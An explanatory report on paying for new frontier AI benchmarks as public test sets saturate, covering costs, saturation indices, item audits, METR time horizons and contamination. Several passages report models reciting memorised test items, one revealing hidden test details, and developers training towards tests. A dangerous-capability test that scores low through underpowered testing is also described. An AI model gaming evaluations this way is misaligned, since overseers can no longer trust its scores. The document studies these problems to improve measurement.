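# Paying for new frontier AI benchmarks as public test sets are exhausted

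## What a benchmark is and what the money pays for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the test as a shared way of comparing methods. Building, running, repairing and eventually replacing a benchmark all cost money.

### One question and its score

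In January 2025, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. To answer one of its questions, a model must give the number of paired tendons that a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the model being tested gives its reasoning, a final answer and a figure for its confidence. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the final answer with the one on file, allowing for harmless differences of format, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The score is the percentage of right answers over 2,500 questions. At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was also the grader and took only the questions without images. By August 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page was 55.5%,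 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A developer is a company that trains models, and an evaluator is an organisation that builds benchmarks or runs models on them. One organisation can be both, as Google is.

A benchmark's headline score depends on the scoring rule as much as on the items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a Google benchmark of 544 very easy prompts. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them (there are four). The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and four closely related prompts, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%.

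### Who can see the items

A public test set consists of items that anyone can read, often with their answers. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Publishing a test lets outsiders rerun it and find its mistakes. It can also lead to contamination, which means that test items or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory. Benchmark makers can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them before training, but Reuel and colleagues point out that benchmark makers cannot force any developer to do so.

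The alternative is a private test set, whose items the evaluator keeps from the public, though a developer that paid for them may have seen them. A holdout set is stricter because the evaluator withholds its items or answers from every developer, including the one that paid, and uses them to check the scores on the remaining items.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how the check works. According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, it has 1,000 public training tasks and three sets of 120 tasks each, one public, one semi-private and one private. The makers matched the three sets so that their scores are comparable. If a model does much better on the public set than on a hidden one, contamination is a likely explanation. But somebody has to run the comparison and publish it. Humanity's Last Exam also has a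 holdout set, but Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reported no results on that set when it first published its leaderboard for the exam.

### What each stage costs somebody

Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and divided a benchmark's life into the stages of design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. These stages are somewhat too broad for budgeting.

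The money first pays subject and measurement experts to design the benchmark. They decide what ability to test, which tasks represent it, and what score random guessing would earn. Design is easy to skimp on because the damage appears later. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that many had unclear definitions and only 16% used statistical tests. Without such tests, readers can't tell whether one model's small lead over another is due to chance.

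Writing the questions can take a large number of experts. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote for Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At most 550 questions won money, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public ones earned their writers only co-authorship of the paper. A funder who treats the prize pool as the full cost of the questions will therefore badly underestimate that cost. The next benchmark may not be able to attract writers by offering co-authorship of a famous paper.

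Most submissions then fail. Phan and colleagues tested every question on several frontier models before submission and rejected those the models could answer. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review, about five for every question in the public set. The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews meant to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the final set.

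Expert review has to be good because the difficulty filter before it lets mistakes through along with hard questions. Every model will also fail a question whose recorded answer is wrong. The filter also skews the ranking, because GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all served as filters and then appeared in the launch table, at a disadvantage against models that had not. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low launch scores were partly by design.

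A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the model. To get one, the evaluator pays people with the right skills to take the test under conditions close to the model's. Reuel and colleagues list a human performance level as a mark of good design, since a score of 55% means little without one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that such baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. If a test spans a hundred subjects, it is hard even to decide who has the right skills to take it.

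Then comes the running of the models, a bill that returns with every new release. For the hummingbird question it is small: one prompt, one answer, one comparison. It grows with agent runs. An agent run is one attempt by a model at a task of many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web service. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page sets out how that company, which tests models and publishes rankings, builds version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index out of nine benchmarks. Five of them show the range:

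| Benchmark | What the model does | Items | Attempts at each | Scoring | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Answers short questions | 1,000 | 1 | A model compares the answer with the key | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works at a command line | 66 | 3 | Software tests, pass or fail | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source programs | 132 | 3 | Software tests and a model judge; one failed blocking check means zero | Yes |
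| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office workflows in web software | 657 | 1 | Objectives completed; zero for breaking a guardrail | Yes |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for longer office projects | 91 | 1 | Comparison of models' work in pairs | Yes |

Six of the nine benchmarks give the model tools, and one pass through those six takes 1,752 attempts per model. Tasks are repeated because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and without several runs nobody can tell how much of a gap between two models is noise. Even so, 14 of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined in 2024 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

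Grading also gets more expensive as the work becomes more open-ended, because an essay or a proof can't be checked against a one-line answer. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, suggests using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. This way the evaluator doesn't have to create a grading system, though someone still has to pay for the judges' time.

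Corrections to a benchmark start on the day of release. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) held a public review period after publication and invited reports of faulty questions. An early version had 3,000 questions, and the current one has 2,500. Scores from before and after such a change come from different tests. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) therefore recommends version control, so that readers can tell from the date of a result which version the model took. Someone must also answer correspondence and maintain the code, and grants that end at publication don't fund that work.

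Replacement and retirement come last. Reuel and colleagues give three grounds for retiring a benchmark: the best models have reached its ceiling, the task has lost its relevance, or something better exists. Retiring it means telling users, archiving the data and code, and marking the benchmark as retired wherever its scores appear. *Deprecating Benchmarks* advises makers to write the retirement plan when they create the benchmark, which is also when a funder can still insist on one. In practice, an evaluator often decides for the makers. For example, Artificial Analysis now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam under "legacy" evaluations and instead uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 of its questions.

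### What people use the scores for

The most familiar use of benchmarks is comparing products. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers read them when they choose one. Developers don't have to explain which scores they publish, so they can leave out a test on which their model does poorly. Some also build the tests. Google's staff wrote the items of Humanity's First Exam, chose its scoring rule and published results for Google's models beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only about a fifth of the prompts are public, so rivals have to rely on Google's account of the rest.

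Benchmark scores also affect funding. ARC Prize's *Benchmarks Matter*, a 2025 submission to the US government, argues that the way people evaluate models shapes investment cycles, government procurement and trade policy. ARC Prize makes benchmarks and was asking for public support of organisations like itself, so it had reason to rate their importance highly. But history supports the link to investment. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the AI systems of the day could not beat plain statistical methods. That result helped cause a long shortage of AI funding. In 2012 a neural network's easy win on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, had the opposite effect. Companies seeking investment therefore have good reason to want a similar success. ARC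 Prize found organisations eager to announce their results on its puzzles, and it recruited outside academics to audit the testing on its hidden set.

A third use is directing research. Krier and Wang observe in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* that developers steer their systems by aiming for high scores on particular benchmarks. Even people with nothing to sell therefore have a stake in which benchmarks exist. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* advises anyone who wants to influence the field to define metrics that track the problems they care about. A charity might pay for a benchmark to influence the field in this way, and its choice of subject affects what other people work on.

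The last use reverses the incentive, because the developer wants a low score. Regulators and developers run these tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a weapon. But a model that has the ability can easily score low anyway if the task is broken, or if the evaluator allows too few attempts or provides the wrong tools. Spending too little on the test can therefore produce the reassuring result, which gives a payer who hopes for that result a reason to underspend.

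Stanford AIMS Lab sorts these uses into two types, the compass and the certificate. A compass has to rank models correctly. If model A beats model B on the test, A should really be the better model, but it matters little whether the true figure is 60% or 70%. A certificate has to measure the level of performance accurately, because somebody will rely on the system at that level. A funder should decide which one it is paying for before the design stage, since a certificate needs human baselines, repeated runs and realistic tasks that a compass can partly do without.

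### Who pays, and the difficulty

AI developers pay to build their own benchmarks or commission them from outside evaluators, and they may own the test items they commission. Investors buy shares in model evaluation companies to earn a return. Customers pay evaluators for advice on which model to use. Data suppliers such as Scale AI, which sell training material and expert labour to developers, run benchmarks that also advertise what they sell. Philanthropies give grants, usually to support a cause. Governments pay through research agencies and standards bodies. ARC Prize reports that the White House has given several of these bodies, including the National Science Foundation, the job of leading evaluation science. A pooled fund collects money from several payers and lets a body that none of them controls decide how to spend it.

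Anyone who pays for a benchmark is buying something with a short useful life. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 showed saturation, meaning that the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU, a broad exam from 2021, was still in general use when the best models passed 90% on it about four years later. Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be the last of its kind, reached the legacy list in 21 months.

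Replacements for exhausted test sets are harder to make. IFP, a US policy institute, argues that evaluation is cheap, since a few committed people can launch an influential benchmark while training a frontier model costs billions. The comparison is fair, but few payers other than developers have budgets that large. It also fits benchmarks made of short questions better than those that require agent runs. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while there is no comparably clear method for making meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an evaluator that specialises in long tasks, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A company that spends billions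 on training can easily afford even an expensive benchmark, but its own models will be among those tested.

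## How to tell when a benchmark is used up

Before paying for a new benchmark, a funder should check whether the old one is used up, and the top score alone isn't enough to tell. A large test can still distinguish a model that scores 95% from one that scores 90%, while a small test may not distinguish 40% from 35%. Scores can also stop rising because the questions models still miss are faulty, in which case even a perfect model would appear stuck.

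### Measuring how crowded the top is

Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation because a test can still rank models when all of them outperform people. They built an index of how crowded the top scores are, which can be calculated from just a leaderboard and the number of test items.

The calculation starts with the top score, s1, and the fifth-best score, s5, both written as fractions. It then estimates how large a gap chance alone could produce. For a benchmark of n items, the researchers use an "effective" size of n_eff = √n, and the standard error of the gap is

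SE = √[ (s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / n_eff ]

Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s1 − s5) / SE, and the index is exp(−R²). If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. The researchers sort the results into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

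The formula uses the square root of n because the benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With n itself, the largest benchmarks would have tiny errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. The square root shrinks those differences, but it is a choice that greatly affects which benchmarks count as saturated.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, so n_eff is 20. The two terms in the formula, 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, add up to 0.1792. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.095. The gap of 0.04 is 0.42 times the standard error (R = 0.42), so the index is about 0.84, which is high. If n_eff is the full 400 instead, with the same scores and items, the standard error falls to 0.021, R rises to 1.89 and the index drops to about 0.03, which is low.

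Even the "low" result doesn't mean the benchmark ranks these models well. By the usual 95% standard, a gap counts as real only if R exceeds 1.96, and here R is 1.89. Reaching that threshold would take about 430 items. With the square root included, the same gap would need about 185,000 items, so the index can't be read as an ordinary significance test.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on this choice. When they replaced √n with n, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. The researchers report that most of the moves were to a neighbouring bin.

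The study's count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 depends on the same choice between √n and n. The count uses √n and includes benchmarks in the high and very high bins, 14 of them in the very high bin. Using n lowers every benchmark's index, so the count could only fall, and it would probably fall a lot because so many benchmarks change bins. The count also depends on the sample. The researchers drew many of the benchmarks from developers' own reports, kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, and then added others to fill gaps. "Nearly half" therefore describes well-known text benchmarks and is weak evidence about obscure ones.

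A funder with ten benchmarks can reasonably use the index to decide which to examine first, since the order it gives is fairly stable. But a contract that ends payment once the index passes 0.7 would be a mistake, because either side could move the benchmark across that line by arguing for a different n_eff. The index also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. Five similar models from one developer would raise it, and so could missing results from a strong rival. The index only suits scores that average over a fixed set of items, so a benchmark that compares models' work in pairs, such as AA-Briefcase, needs its own estimate of error.

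### Crowded scores with room above them

The formula does not account for how close scores are to the ceiling. If the best model in the example scored 12% and the fifth-best 8%, the two terms would swap values and the index would still be 0.84, even though nearly all of the benchmark would be left to solve, compared with very little at 92%.

Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, where the top models have similar scores that are far from the ceiling. It may mean that current models share a weakness, or that the test is too noisy to show their differences. Stagnation can end suddenly. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the puzzles described earlier, as a case where a change in how models were built ended it. A funder who had retired the benchmark during the flat period would have lost a good way to detect that change.

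Keeping a stagnant benchmark is also fairly cheap, since its items already exist and the main expense is running new models on them. But the funder should first check that the low scores reflect the models' abilities, because five models that all lack a working tool will look equally weak.

Real saturation isn't always bad news. If the items are sound and cover the ability well, scores crowded near the maximum mean that the models can do the task. The benchmark no longer ranks the leading models, but it may still be useful, for example to check that a cheaper model reaches the same level. The worst case, according to Akhtar and colleagues, is saturation on a benchmark with known faults, because people then wrongly believe that the question of what models can do is settled.

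### Faulty items that cap the score

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had stalled at around 80% by early 2026. The remaining fifth of the problems may have been too hard for the models of the time, or may have been broken.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It must write a fix that passes all the tests from the project's own repair, without seeing those tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-bench Verified later rose only six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

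OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause by reviewing the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

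In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

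The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, so applying it to the whole benchmark exaggerates the damage. The 82 problems are 16.4% of all 500. Still, if no model could legitimately solve any of them, the real ceiling was 83.6%, less than three points above the best score, and the benchmark was close to saturation when it seemed to have a fifth of its range left.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. Because of this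 contamination, some of the last few points on the benchmark measured memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

Deleting the 82 faulty problems would have left OpenAI with a saturated benchmark. Of the 418 remaining problems, o3 already solved 362 consistently. Only 56 hard problems with no known fault would have been left to separate the stronger models that came after o3, and those models may have seen some of the answers.

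OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, judging 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

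These faults pushed scores in both directions. Some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that incomplete work passed. If the broken tasks, 30% of the benchmark, had all been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10% of the benchmark. An audit that only looks at failures will miss the tests that are too lenient.

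OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones the industry drops. In its favour, it published examples of the faults, and it had built one of the benchmarks it criticised and recommended another.

### When no task is hard enough

A developer or regulator can show that a model is below some level of ability only if the model fails enough tasks at that level. Once it stops failing them, the benchmark can still set a lower bound on the model's ability, but not an upper bound.

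METR ran into this problem in 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

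p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

where t is the time a person needs, a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which happens when log t = a/b. A model with a horizon of two hours is one that should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may need much less time.

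The tasks that a model fails determine where the curve drops. If the model succeeds on almost every task, a curve that drops just beyond the longest tasks fits the data about as well as one that drops far beyond them.

METR's January 2026 update enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks after the update, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval was now 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before METR added the new tasks.

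The lower end of that interval still supports the claim that the model could do about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. But the upper end, 66 hours, is well over a working week, so the result couldn't rule out that the model would manage a week's work. Understanding AI quotes David Rein, who works at METR, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Cotra writes that it had become very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

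In its February 2026 progress report, METR called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The estimates also became more sensitive to how METR analysed the data. In a March post, METR said that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. A funder can check for this warning sign without new data by asking the evaluator to redo the analysis with other reasonable settings. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

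Once a benchmark is used up, evaluators have to rely on other evidence, which may be weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 also saturated the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models fell below one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't repeat a survey of Anthropic's employees.

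METR replaced the suite's upper end in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update, and it can now measure results that in May were too high for the old suite to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

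However, the longer scale rests on weaker human data. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes, and even in the earlier January suite METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are therefore good enough for following the pace of progress, but not for determining whether a model is below a 40-hour limit, because that systematic error could turn a true 40 hours into a reported 17 or 92.

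The open-ended tasks also restored some headroom. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. But there are few of these tasks, and people have to score the results, so the tasks don't yet support a precise upper bound.

### Which checks to make, and in what order

The funder should first check whether the benchmark still separates the models its users care about. The index is good enough for a first look. If it is high, the funder should ask the evaluator for results on every item from several runs of each leading model. All the models answer the same items, so comparing them item by item usually reveals smaller differences than comparing two averages. If the gaps remain in this comparison, the funder should keep the benchmark. For a certificate, the equivalent check is whether the confidence interval lies clearly on one side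 of the level that matters.

If the models can't be told apart, reviewers should read the items before discussing the ceiling, because the ceiling is unknown until the faulty items are removed. They should read all the items that strong models keep failing and a sample of those the models pass, and test whether models can recite the answers. This takes a lot of work. The audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers for 138 problems. AI agents can do the first round, as they did for SWE-bench Pro, though the human reviewers there found more faults.

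Repairing a benchmark makes sense if it leaves enough sound, hard items. The funder should ask for that number before paying, since 56 out of 418 would have been a poor result. The leading models must also be rerun on the repaired benchmark. If they have memorised the answers, only new items will help.

Once the faulty items are removed, the next step is to compare the best score with the corrected ceiling. If the score is still far below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and the right decision is to keep it and rerun it when new models appear. If the score is close to the ceiling, the choice is between extending the benchmark and retiring it.

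Extension works when harder tasks of the same kind exist and the old tasks can stay in the suite to link old and new scores. The difficulty is adding tasks that are long enough. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. To last one year from today's level of one working week, a suite would need tasks that take an expert about ten weeks. To last two years, it would need tasks that take an expert about two years. The calculation is rough because a tenfold increase in task length isn't equally hard for models at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots next to the horizons, especially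 when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A funder can make those plots a condition of paying for the extension.

The funder should retire a benchmark when the items are sound, models have mastered them, and nobody can write harder ones that test the same ability. It should also retire one when the answers have leaked and replacing the items would cost as much as starting again. The funder should repeat these checks after each major model release. If it reviewed benchmarks only once a year, it could have missed the whole rise in SWE-bench Pro scores from 23% to 80%.

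## Why public test sets saturate quickly

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the latest set of interactive puzzles from ARC Prize, rose even more in the same time. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of its environments and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

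The perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the adapted setup added almost 30 points. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. By these standard-setup scores, Anthropic's model leads and ARC-AGI-3 is not yet saturated, although someone who saw only the 100% would think it was.

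A public test set can saturate because models improve at the ability it tests, its items leak into training data, developers train towards it, or it has too few items to show small differences between models. A funder who misjudges the cause may pay for a replacement that saturates just as quickly.

### Models improve at the task

Because a benchmark's items stay the same, any test of an ability that models are gaining will eventually saturate, even if its makers keep the items from leaking.

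A public test set can saturate suddenly because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as training computation increases. They stay low for a long time, climb quickly through the middle and flatten near the top. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits curves to the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at different amounts of training computation. An S-shaped curve fits about as well as a more flexible one.

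A very low launch score is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will stay useful. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that benchmark in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. Benchmark makers often get a low starting score by keeping only the questions that current models fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. A funder can learn little from such a score about how much models must improve to answer those questions.

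The best evidence that a high score reflects ability is an equally high score on items the model can't have seen. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports such a check on ProntoQA, a benchmark of script-generated logic puzzles. The researchers replaced all the names and concepts in the script (for example, "animal" became "angel"), generated new puzzles and ran the models again. Memorised answers can't explain the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the new puzzles, which ranged from 99.3% to 100% depending on the prompting method.

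With the plainest prompt, Gemini's score rose from 89.7% on the original puzzles to 99.3% on the new ones. Contamination would have made the new score lower, so something else must have raised it by almost ten points, and a single before-and-after comparison should be interpreted cautiously. A smaller model, Falcon3 10B, scored significantly lower on the new puzzles, so the same benchmark can measure ability in one model and partly measure memory in another.

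### Items leak into training data

People copy public benchmarks into code repositories, papers and forum posts, and the programs that collect training text pick up the copies. In training, a model learns to predict the next words of that text, so if a question and its answer appear in it often enough, the model can produce the answer without working it out.

Researchers can look for leaked items by searching the training text directly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool that searches internet-sized collections for exact wording. A search of DCLM-baseline, a public training collection with text up to 2022, found contamination in 27.7% of MMLU entries, 16.2% of entries in its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 32.6% of entries in ARC-Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so the matching text was online before the benchmark existed. A funder paying for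 "new" items therefore has reason to ask where the writers got them.

These percentages measure exposure, but a developer may have filtered the items out, and a copy on the web may lack the answer. The figures also vary with the method and the text searched. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) found that 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions were contaminated, half the rate above. The highest rate for a single subject was 66.7%, in philosophy, but the 513 questions cover 57 subjects, an average of nine each, so that figure may represent only six of nine questions.

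Reddy estimated that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the category. That audit covered older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but a boost of that size would be enough to reorder leading models that are a point or two apart.

Stronger evidence comes from models that recite a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which uses "benchleaking" to mean contamination, examines four public base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, apart from spacing and capital letters.

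Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced from memory 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, along with the reference solutions. In one run it continued through the next four problems in order and kept a spelling mistake ("examble") from the original. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

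The researchers then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for any leaked item. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

This correction is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. It leaves ERNIE with 3.7% on HumanEval, which surely understates the model's ability. It can also be too lenient, since it misses paraphrased items and items the model has memorised but didn't write out. The 16.6 points ERNIE lost are therefore a rough measure of how much of its score is in doubt.

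Leakage also varies greatly between benchmarks. None of the four models reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless list it as contaminated, and they found that its top five scores were within one point of each other.

The leading closed models are harder to check because outsiders can't see their training data or base versions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary access. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply missing parts of test items that can't be worked out from the meaning of the question, such as the next answer option. All three guessed correctly far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. They sometimes guessed correctly on the new items too, perhaps because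 the options followed a pattern, so a few correct guesses on an old benchmark wouldn't prove much without the comparison.

Researchers can estimate how much leakage changes a score by writing new items that match the old ones and testing models on both sets. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. A lower score on the new items suggests that some of the old score came from familiarity with the old items, provided that the new ones are no harder.

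### Developers train towards the test

A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark without training on the test items. The benchmark reveals the subjects, the format and what earns credit, so the developer can write, generate or buy thousands of similar tasks and train the model on them.

The most recent comparison of original and altered tasks concerns coding agents and starts from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve tried to limit contamination by writing the 113 tasks from scratch and never adding them to the public projects they are based on. Lo and Lo (2026) created MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, sometimes in small ways such as asking for lower-case file names, and updating the solutions and tests to match.

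*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of both sets. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are consistent with the models having overfitted to the original tasks.

Lower scores on the altered tasks could mean that models are familiar with the originals, or that the altered tasks are harder. To tell which, someone would have to time skilled people on both versions or test a capable model trained before DeepSWE came out. If familiarity is the main cause, writing tasks from scratch protected DeepSWE only until its release.

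A model's output may also include details of a test that weren't in its prompt. Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores agents with public software tests that are hidden from the agents while they work. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions don't specify vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the tests check.

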